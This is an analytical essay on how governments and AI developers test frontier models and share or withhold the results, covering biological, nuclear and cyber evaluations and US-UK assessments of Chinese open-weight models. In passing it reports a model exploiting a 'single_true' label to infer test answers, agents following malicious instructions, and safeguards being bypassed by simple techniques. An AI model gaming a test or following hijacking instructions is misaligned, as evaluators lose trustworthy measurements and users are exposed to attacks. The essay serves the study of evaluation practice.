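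Members of the network have also published a series of posts on the open questions. In its post, ISED asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and any conflicts of interest, and refers readers to a post by the EU's AI Office on which risks a test addresses. UK AISI summarises two others. In one, France's institute asks evaluators to start with the decision a test will inform and to be clear about the test's limitations. In the other, Singapore's institute recommends measuring how an AI system reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself.

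### Named models in the US-UK tests

The American and British institutes disclosed much more when they worked as a pair. In November 2024, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that they had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested OpenAI's o1 soon afterwards, and published results for both models by name once the models were on the market. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development, and the institutes compared the scores with those of other models.

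So the same two institutes published more about dangerous abilities than the Network later did about fraud, which the sensitivity of the subject can't explain. A pre-deployment test is meant to produce findings about one model, and the developer has agreed to the test. In the Network, nine governments would have had to agree on a public comparison of companies, some of them based in members' own countries, such as Mistral in France.

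The two institutes have continued to work together, writing a paper on analysing test logs, which NAAIMES recommends, and assessing Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China. UK AISI still publishes scores for named models, though the US centre has reportedly stopped publishing its research.

US participation in the Network had already become less steady. The reports on the language and agent exercises don't list the US as a participant, although the cyber teams used the US centre's version of Cybench. The Korea AI Safety Institute notes that after the change of US administration and the Paris summit of February 2025, the Network's chair was not decided until July. The US was active again by December, when it hosted the San Diego meeting.

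### China's absence

China is not a member of the Network, and none of the reports on the three exercises lists a Chinese participant. The US government also sees the Network partly as a way to compete. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST writes that one aim of US participation is to "counter authoritarian influence".

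If China joined, its most likely representative would be the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese research institutions launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to the institutes abroad. It would be an unusual member because it is a coalition rather than a government office, and NIST describes the Network as made up of government bodies.

Chinese testers can read the Network's guidance, but they don't take part in the joint debugging through which Singapore discovered that its maths score was six points too low. The debugging worked because members concealed very little from one another. The members' testers knew which models they were testing and could read the full transcripts, and they withheld the models' identities only from the public. The exercises are good evidence that allies can improve their methods together, but they don't show that a government can do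 this while hiding its results from its partner.

Trust also affected how the institutes treated the error. When Singapore's score came out too low, the other two teams helped look for a bug. If a rival reported a score six points too low for its own model, others might suspect it had done so on purpose, and without the transcripts it would have trouble proving otherwise.

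## Biological and nuclear evaluations, where the test itself is sensitive

The American, British and Singaporean testers could debug their software together because they were using school maths problems, which are safe to share. Biological and nuclear evaluations are harder to work on jointly because a realistic question about making a weapon is hazardous in itself, and its answer key is more so. A second tester needs these parts of the method most, yet they can be dangerous to hand over even before anyone has run the test on a model.

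### Questions next to the hazard

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to build a test of dangerous knowledge that anyone could download. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) cost more than $200,000 to develop and has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The team sorted knowledge into general science that a model ought to have, plainly hazardous information, and a band in between, and took its questions from that middle band. Some cover work that precedes the dangerous research, some cover a neighbouring subject, and others cover one of several components that an attacker would have to combine. The team hopes that a model which knows nothing about the middle band won't know the hazardous part either.

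The team then dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Most of the worries concerned biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers also helped check the benchmark against US export controls.

Li and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. They put more weight on a low score, which suggests that the model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. That inference depends on how closely the proxy questions track hazardous knowledge. To check this, they made models forget the proxy material, and they report that the models also lost more hazardous knowledge. Repeating that check requires access to more dangerous questions than the public ones.

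A public test also becomes less useful over time. In 2024 the open models the team tested scored between 64% and 75% on the biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%. Epoch AI, a research group, has since found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk have saturated, meaning models now score about as high as the tests allow. Researchers still use WMDP for its other purpose, measuring how well they can make a model forget a subject, as *ICCU* does.

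### Closed questions and open scores

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio made a harder test, the Virology Capabilities Test, and restricted who could see it. The test has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, many with images. SecureBio chose methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses and left out overtly hazardous material. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, safety teams, regulators and academic researchers in the field can get the questions.

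OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%.

Models now score far higher than experts. In April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test (though experts often answer only some of the questions). SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for that model, and OpenAI reports 55.78% for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio also runs a public dashboard with its scores for models from nine companies.

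So a reader in Beijing can look up an American model's virology scores but not the test questions. The Forum's tiers make much the same distinction, and again the concern is criminals and terrorists rather than a rival government.

Restricting access to the questions causes some confusion about how many there are. SecureBio counts 322, whereas *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a full set of 279, of which 172 need images. That leaves 107 text-only questions, but *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports 101. The developers may have used different versions, but an outsider can't compare the questions to find out. A version number and a list of question identifiers would show whether they did, without revealing any virology.

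Some question sets are even more sensitive. The Forum paid for a benchmark of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and its developers held back the questions and the accompanying papers for an information hazard review. The Forum also helped fund a laboratory uplift study on the condition that biosafety and national security experts see the results before publication. The results of that study might also have been hazardous.

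### The STREAM reporting standard

If outsiders can't see the questions, they need some other way to judge whether a test was any good. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what AI developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts and published the first version in August 2025. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

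- the threat the test is about, what score would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and a sample question with an answer
- the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how graders worked and how often they agreed
- which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards on, and how it elicited the model's abilities
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
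- how human experts did, and who those experts were
- what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and who disagreed

Each criterion earns a full point, half a point or nothing. The points measure only the reporting, so a company could describe a bad test perfectly and get full marks.

McCaslin and colleagues deal with hazardous detail in two ways, one of which is redaction. In their model example, they blank out the pathogen, the trait and the laboratory steps, but they keep the structure of the task, say roughly how many words are missing, and note that the question is of about average difficulty for the set. Readers can see how demanding the test is while learning almost nothing about how to pass it.

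The other is attestation, where a developer may leave something out of its report if it shows the missing part to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. This seems like a good solution between allies, but between the United States and China it shifts the problem from trusting the developer to trusting the institute. Beijing would have little reason to accept the word of an American or British institute about an American model.

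Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. At least one company met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, fully or in part. No company gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. Fear of helping an attacker may explain the first two gaps but not the third, since a company can say what score would have worried it without mentioning any biology.

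They also found a case where a missing detail about method hid a finding. OpenAI had reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on an early form of the virology test. The missing detail was that OpenAI had used an easier format, with one correct answer per question. In SecureBio's stricter format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the newer model was better, and scores on the easier test had probably hit a ceiling.

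OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra does better on several of these points. For the virology test, it gives the number of questions, who wrote them, the strict scoring rule, the experts' results and a warning threshold of 31%, roughly the score the top fifth of experts can reach, but no sample question. On elicitation, OpenAI says that it tried various methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", and that the scores are a lower bound, which is too little detail for a tester in another country to repeat much of the work.

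Companies are more willing to publish their overall judgement. Anthropic treats its Mythos 5 model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones. It said the second judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

Biologists had this argument long before AI evaluators did. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers.

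The board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government announced this advice in December 2011. It had no legal force, but the journals held the papers back during the debate. The conclusion was already known by then, because Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September.

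The plan required a way to give the details to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them, but nobody managed to set one up. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that this couldn't be done quickly and favoured full publication after a delay. On 29 and 30 March the board considered revised versions of the papers and reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that the details could help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence.

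The board wanted to share the finding and withhold the method, which is the opposite of the usual proposal for AI. The difference makes sense because a skilled reader can make a virus from a published method, but reading how to test an AI model doesn't give anyone the model. Publishing the method is less safe, though, when the test consists of questions about weapons.

The split between method and finding was also less clear than the board's first advice suggests. The genetic changes in the virus were a result of the experiments, but they were also what another laboratory would most want in order to repeat them. Similarly, a transcript in which an AI model correctly answers a weapons question is a result of the evaluation, and it also contains information that could help someone build a weapon.

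### Nuclear tests and Restricted Data

For nuclear weapons, the law largely determines what can be shared. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, on producing the special materials they need, and on using those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them.

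The US government has applied the Atomic Energy Act's definition of restricted data to private citizens before. In 1979 it won a temporary court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article about the hydrogen bomb based on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so the courts never settled how far the definition extends. Read literally, it would cover a correct weapon design that a language model pieced together from public documents.

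An AI company without security clearances therefore can't write the best test questions or see the answer key. It also can't have its model's answers marked, because if an official told it which of ten answers were right, it would learn ten facts about nuclear weapons. In biology, a tester can hide the questions and publish the score, but in a nuclear evaluation a score for each question would reveal secrets. When OpenAI tested its o1 model in 2024, it used only unclassified material and said this limited what it could conclude about help with nuclear weapons.

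In 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA specialists tested Claude models in a classified setting. They gave Anthropic only high-level measures and guidance, so the company knew less than the government about what its own models could do in this area. Anthropic does not publish the results.

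Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were cleared to see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and wrote a few hundred artificial prompts to test it, so it didn't have to hand over users' conversations. NNSA experts checked whether the labels were right. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts with no false alarms.

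If 100 of the prompts were harmless, the second figure, zero false alarms, would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7% under the Wilson formula. Anthropic did find false alarms when it ran the classifier on real traffic, after news from the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons for ordinary reasons.

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the other members of the Frontier Model Forum so that they could build something similar with the NNSA. It published the steps and the accuracy figures but kept the warning signs private. That seems right, because a list of what worries the NNSA would also show what it thinks matters in building a bomb. A competitor that wants its own list has to get it from the government, which American companies can do in a way that Chinese companies can't. The United States can share some Restricted Data with Britain under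 a 1958 defence agreement, but it has no such agreement with China.

### What evaluators can still exchange

In August 2026 two non-profit groups, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Washington and Concordia AI in Beijing, described a working group for people who run biological evaluations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) sets very cautious rules. Members may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and only at a level that wouldn't help anyone carry out an experiment. They may not exchange exact prompts, ways around safeguards, unpublished questions or unpublished results, and they may not share a restricted result even with the names removed.

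Evaluators can still discuss a fair amount, starting with how to write questions. For one of its tests, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down procedures they had used themselves, change any that came from a publication, and then invent three realistic mistakes for each. Other experts reviewed the resulting 156 questions on 52 procedures, and 12 more took the test to provide a baseline. A Chinese institute could use the same method with its own scientists without seeing any American questions. NTI allows for this, since the group may outline studies that each organisation then carries out alone.

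Evaluators can also share flaws they find in their tests. OpenAI retired a protein test partly because some versions of its model had inferred how many answers were correct from a label containing "single_true" in the test's software. Other testers can learn from that flaw without learning any dangerous biology. Evaluators can share harmless stand-in tests too, such as a newer OpenAI test in which the model predicts how a virus that infects only bacteria will evolve.

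Statistical conventions are the safest item on the list, and they can change an evaluation's conclusion. On a private set of 60 questions about laboratory know-how, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's warning threshold of 80%. But the model had refused many of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to be on the safe side, which raises the score to 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out when it corrects a score, which would give about 86% here. Two governments that hadn't agreed on how to treat refusals could disagree about whether the same answers put the model over the threshold.

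The group also plans to give members the same published or hypothetical result and ask what each would do about it. If members disagree, the group will try to find out whether the cause is the evidence, the threat model or each organisation's decision rules. No one has to reveal a new score to do this.

Under these rules, evaluators can't check each other's claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. An outsider would usually want the questions, prompts and transcripts to do that, and the rules exclude all of them unless somebody has already published them. Tests that use cryptography to hide their questions might eventually solve part of this problem. For now, a Chinese evaluator who reads that an American model failed a biology test can ask how the Americans made the test, but has to take their word for how hard they tried to get the model to pass.

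## United States and British evaluations of Chinese open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the weights), run the model on their own computers and test it for as long as they like, so nobody has to rely on the developer's claims about what it can do. The US government has tested a series of Chinese models this way, working with Britain on one of them, and published the results, including how well the models can hack. Rivals usually want to keep such results to themselves, but these are about Chinese models rather than American or British ones.

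### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

CAISI published the first of these evaluations, on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, at the end of September 2025. CAISI said the models lagged behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their security flaws and censorship might pose risks to US national security. Agents built on a DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions.

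In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on eight benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking challenges that the Network had also used, K2 Thinking solved 40% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. The gap was smaller on a second hacking benchmark, CVE-Bench, where K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and GPT-5 scored 65.6%. K2 Thinking beat every other model on one of the two maths tests. CAISI also measured how often the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points, which was about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. It also reported how many people had downloaded the model, which has little to do with danger but matters to a government watching a commercial competitor.

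DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in spring 2026. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five subjects and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models only about two months old. CAISI's suite included two tests that developers could not easily have trained on: a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, and PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language. V4 did worse on both. CAISI says it committed to the suite in advance, which answers the suspicion that it picked tests V4 would fail. It also found that V4 cost less to run than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

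That report's evidence on hacking was thin. It came from one benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection of 285 difficult challenges, and V4's score of 32% was an estimate from a subset of them.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the fullest of these reports, at 21 pages. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, is another Beijing developer. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. It also named three stronger American models and gave their scores, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected users.

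CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to work on ten exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) when CAISI didn't say the purpose was criminal. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored those answers for willingness and detail but did not check their accuracy, so the result doesn't show how much accurate information about weapons the model can provide. Even for a rival's models, the dangerous ability that CAISI measures publicly is hacking, and none of its published reports from K2 Thinking to Kimi K3 contains a score for biological weapons capability.

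CAISI published its findings together with unusually full details of its method. The report lists the numerical precision, chips, software and budget CAISI used to run the model. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's own benchmark results to check its setup. A Chinese laboratory could repeat most of the capability tests from this description.

### The 400-point scale

To compare models that took different tests, CAISI borrows a technique from educational testing called item response theory. Given the answers of many students to many exam questions, the technique estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. A model with capability θ, attempting a task of difficulty δ, succeeds with probability

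$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ). Adding 2.303 (the natural logarithm of 10) to θ multiplies the odds by ten on any task. CAISI rescales θ so that this increase equals 400 points, as in chess ratings. An increase of 200 points multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, or about three.

On the overall scale in the DeepSeek report, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

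- Opus 4.6 is 199 points higher. Its odds are 10^(199/400), or 3.1 to 1, which is a 76% chance of success.
- GPT-5.5 is 460 points higher. Its odds are 10^(460/400), or 14 to 1, which is a 93% chance.

An extra 400 points would multiply a model's odds of success by ten, which raises its success rate by a smaller factor. The rate would go from 50% to 91% on one task, and from 1% to about 9% on a much harder one.

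CAISI then plots the scores against release dates and fits a straight line through each country's leading models. The lag is the distance between the two lines along the time axis, about eight months for V4. CAISI calculates the cyber scale separately, using only hacking tests, so a model's position on it can't be compared with its overall position.

A single score per model also hides differences between subjects. The formula assumes that models differ only in general strength, so that a stronger model has better odds on every task. But V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in maths, despite being 199 points lower overall. It was weaker in hacking, software and abstract puzzles. A government worried about cyberattacks needs the separate scores more than the overall one.

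### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make its weights available by 27 July. The British and US governments ran two main tests and published their results on 23 July in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real flaws, all discovered after 2023, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It has to turn the flaw into the most powerful attack it can. That usually happens in stages:

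1. The model reaches the faulty code and makes the program crash.
2. It gains the ability to read and change the program's memory at will.
3. It takes control of what the program does next.
4. It makes the computer run code of the attacker's choosing, which is the most serious outcome.

The test awards up to 16 flags per flaw for progress along this route, and a model's score is the share of available flags it captures. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 earned its score through partial progress and did not reach the last stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20.

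That zero is a stronger result than the overall score, because an exploit that only causes a crash is of limited use to an attacker. But the sample is small, and by the Wilson formula, zero successes in 41 are compatible with a true rate of up to 8.6% on similar flaws. A criminal with many flaws to try, or more computing time for each, might succeed with K3.

The second test was UK AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, which has about 20 simulated machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has 100 million tokens for each attempt. Over ten attempts, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5.

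The institutes conclude from that one run that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone directs it and gives it initial access. They also say the range is easier than a real network because nobody is defending it, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers built in a route to the end.

K3's one success in ten attempts is a very rough measurement, with a Wilson interval of 2% to 40%. Two closed American models had completed the range in six and seven of their ten attempts. The interval for six in ten is 31% to 83%, which overlaps with K3's. The average number of steps is better evidence of the gap because it uses every run.

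The table sets K3's results beside the earlier hacking scores, all of them percentages.

| Chinese model | Test | Its score | American scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Cybench | 40.0 | GPT-5 73.5, Opus 4 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench | 40.0 | GPT-5 73.5, Opus 4 46.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (estimated) | GPT-5.5 71, Opus 4.6 46 |
| GLM-5.2 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | GPT-5.5 70.5, Mythos Preview 65.6, Opus 4.8 48.4 |
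| GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench | 21.4 | Mythos Preview 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7, Opus 4.8 38.1 |
| Kimi K3 | ExploitBench | 32.2 | Unnamed group, average 76.2 |

### Four choices behind the gap

K3 is the only model in the table whose American competitors have no names. Two weeks separate the dates on the GLM-5.2 and K3 assessments, and in the earlier one CAISI had given Opus 4.8 38.1% and GPT-5.5 40.7% on the same benchmark. Both models were already on the market. Against them K3 was 6 to 9 points behind. Against the unnamed group it was 44 points behind, and that comparison produced the headlines. (The testers may have changed their setup in between, since GLM-5.2's score went from 21.4% to 24% without explanation, but a change of that size would not close the difference.)

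The institutes describe the group as the most recent frontier models with strong cyber abilities. That comparison is fair for someone who wants to know how far China is from the best American models, but less useful to a company choosing between K3 and the American model it already pays for. Because the institutes don't name the models, a reader can't check which ones are in the group or whether one exceptional model raised the average. The average is also a finding about American models, and it is higher than any individual score in the earlier report.

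The testers also switched off the American models' safeguard filters, so the American scores don't show what ordinary users, including criminals, can get from those models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Switching off the American filters was the right choice for a test of capability, because otherwise the scores would have reflected refusals as well as skill. But the results may not rank the models correctly by danger, since a weaker model that helps everyone can be more useful to criminals than a stronger one that refuses most of them.

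The third choice was to run only some of the tests. The institutes write only that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" led them to do this. CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 by downloading the weights and using its own servers. K3's weights were not yet out, so the testers probably had to use servers run by someone else, who could have seen the questions. That would be a good reason to hold back private tests. Because fewer tests were run, K3's position on the cyber scale comes from ExploitBench alone, while every other model's comes from a wider range of tasks, and the institutes warn that K3's margin of error is larger.

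The last choice is how much effort to put into eliciting a model's capabilities. UK AISI did no elicitation specific to open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai in its maths tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it, which gives some idea of how much elicitation can matter. Nobody has published a similar figure for hacking, where an agent's tools and working time matter more than the wording of a question.

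UK AISI's omission makes Chinese models look somewhat weaker than they are, and comparing them with an elite group makes the gap look larger. Neither plausibly explains a difference of 0 versus 20 completed exploits. It is safe to conclude that K3 was well behind the best American models in July 2026, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the comparison group.

### Months behind

UK AISI measured the gap in months by testing GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a range called The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, which put it four months behind. On the range, it matched the older Opus 4.5, which put it nearly seven months behind. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

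CAISI had also found that GLM-5.2 was as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, using different tasks. That agreement is the best evidence that the result doesn't depend on one government's choice of tasks.

The two governments present similar results differently. CAISI plots separate lines for American and Chinese models, while UK AISI compares open models with closed ones and says little about nationality. UK AISI says the delay gives network defenders a few months' warning before abilities found only in closed models, behind safeguards, become available to anyone without them. It also points out that developers can't withdraw copies of an open model after releasing it. It estimated that one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are both open.

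In August 2026, Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published an assessment on 17 September that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

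Several other groups tested GLM-5.3 within weeks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers also found the model capable of cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had found for an openly available model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. Its main result, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), was that the model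 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

Estimates of the remaining gap differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matches the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks. A congressional report in November drew a more alarming conclusion from some of the same events.

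### The House report

In the US House of Representatives, the Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The committees found that the models are already widely used, mainly because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models, and that much of this use is hard to track.

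The committees base their main warning about hacking on public evaluations, citing CAISI's judgement of GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's claim that the model can build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. They conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry's estimate suggests that six months is still about right for hacking in general. Both could be right if GLM-5.3 is especially strong at exploits and weaker at other parts of an attack, which would fit its score of 3 out of 13 in Irregular's longer scenarios.

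The committees also received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex, so the US government does withhold some of what it knows. In the public part, the committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". If officials have found such behaviour by other means, they have a familiar reason to keep it secret, since describing it would reveal how they found it.

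### What Washington withholds about American models

An executive order of June 2026 provides for classified testing of advanced models and calls for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most capable ones up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department nonetheless used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

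In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what the government tests for or what result would lead it to hold a model back. This goes further than withholding findings, because the government could publish a list of the subjects it tests, or its procedure for deciding on a release, without revealing anything about any one model.

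In the same summer, CAISI published the settings, budgets and scores from its tests of a Chinese model, while the US government kept both the results and the rules of its pre-release tests of American models from the public. What the government publishes depends on who made the model and whether it is already available, not on whether the information is a method or a finding.

Availability explains much of this, since Chinese laboratories could discover for themselves most of what an American report reveals about GLM-5.2. But it doesn't explain why CAISI published scores for named American models in the same report. Those models ran without their filters, a condition no outside customer can reproduce, so CAISI was willing to disclose something about American capabilities when it needed a comparison for a Chinese model.

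### For and against publishing

The case for publishing evaluation results is strong once a model's weights are out. Secrecy would not keep the information from a determined attacker, who can test the model independently, but a hospital or small company that wants to use the model probably can't run a cyber range to test it. Independent tests also correct developers' claims. V4 is two months behind the best models by DeepSeek's figures and eight months behind by CAISI's, and a buyer who saw only DeepSeek's figures would have been misled about how V4 performs on unfamiliar tasks.

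The argument is weaker before the weights are released. The K3 assessment appeared four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing them and reported that the model's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting attacks. Defenders could use the warning to prepare, but attackers also learned that the model would be worth downloading. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers for biology would allow evaluators to name a model that is already public. K3 was only partly public, since people could use it but not yet download it.

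Faster assessments also tend to be less thorough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed assessments within 72 hours. CAISI took 36 days to assess K2 Thinking, and its GLM-5.2 report is dated 22 days after that model's release. The K3 assessment took seven days, and its estimate of overall hacking ability relied on a single benchmark. A three-day assessment could show users whether a model refuses to write exploits, but it would leave little time to read transcripts, look for faults in the setup or properly test what the model can do.

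The most serious objection is that CAISI has an interest in the outcome. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, and its announcement about DeepSeek listed the models' shortcomings in performance, cost and adoption alongside national security risks. The House committees' first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. A Chinese reader could reasonably see the evaluations as advertising. But CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models, such as V4's low cost and GLM-5.2's complete resistance to the publicly available hijacking attacks CAISI tried. UK AISI, which has less at stake commercially, reached much the same view of GLM-5.2. Any bias is more likely to lie in the choice of comparisons and headlines than in the scores.

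Chinese developers have mostly responded with their own evaluation results. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as falling between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, whereas CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Z.ai had published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, but it did publish them for GLM-5.3, using ExploitBench, the same benchmark CAISI had used. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* gives the company's scores as 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

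The second figure is the more interesting one. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in its own report and at 24% with UK AISI, so a Chinese company and two Western governments, working separately with a public test on a public model, got results within three points of one another. They needed no agreement or exchange of transcripts to do this. Nobody in China can check the American scores in the same way, because the unfiltered versions of those models never left the companies and governments that tested them.

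## How a shared test design can reveal a withheld finding

A government that can't repeat a rival's test may still be able to work out the result from what the testers publish. American officials and judges have argued about this kind of inference for decades, most famously over the hydrogen bomb article that *The Progressive* tried to print in 1979.

Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer with no security clearance and only five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. For six months he toured weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission, interviewed employees and read public material, until he had an account of how the weapon works. In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. When the editors decided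 to print the article anyway, the government sued.

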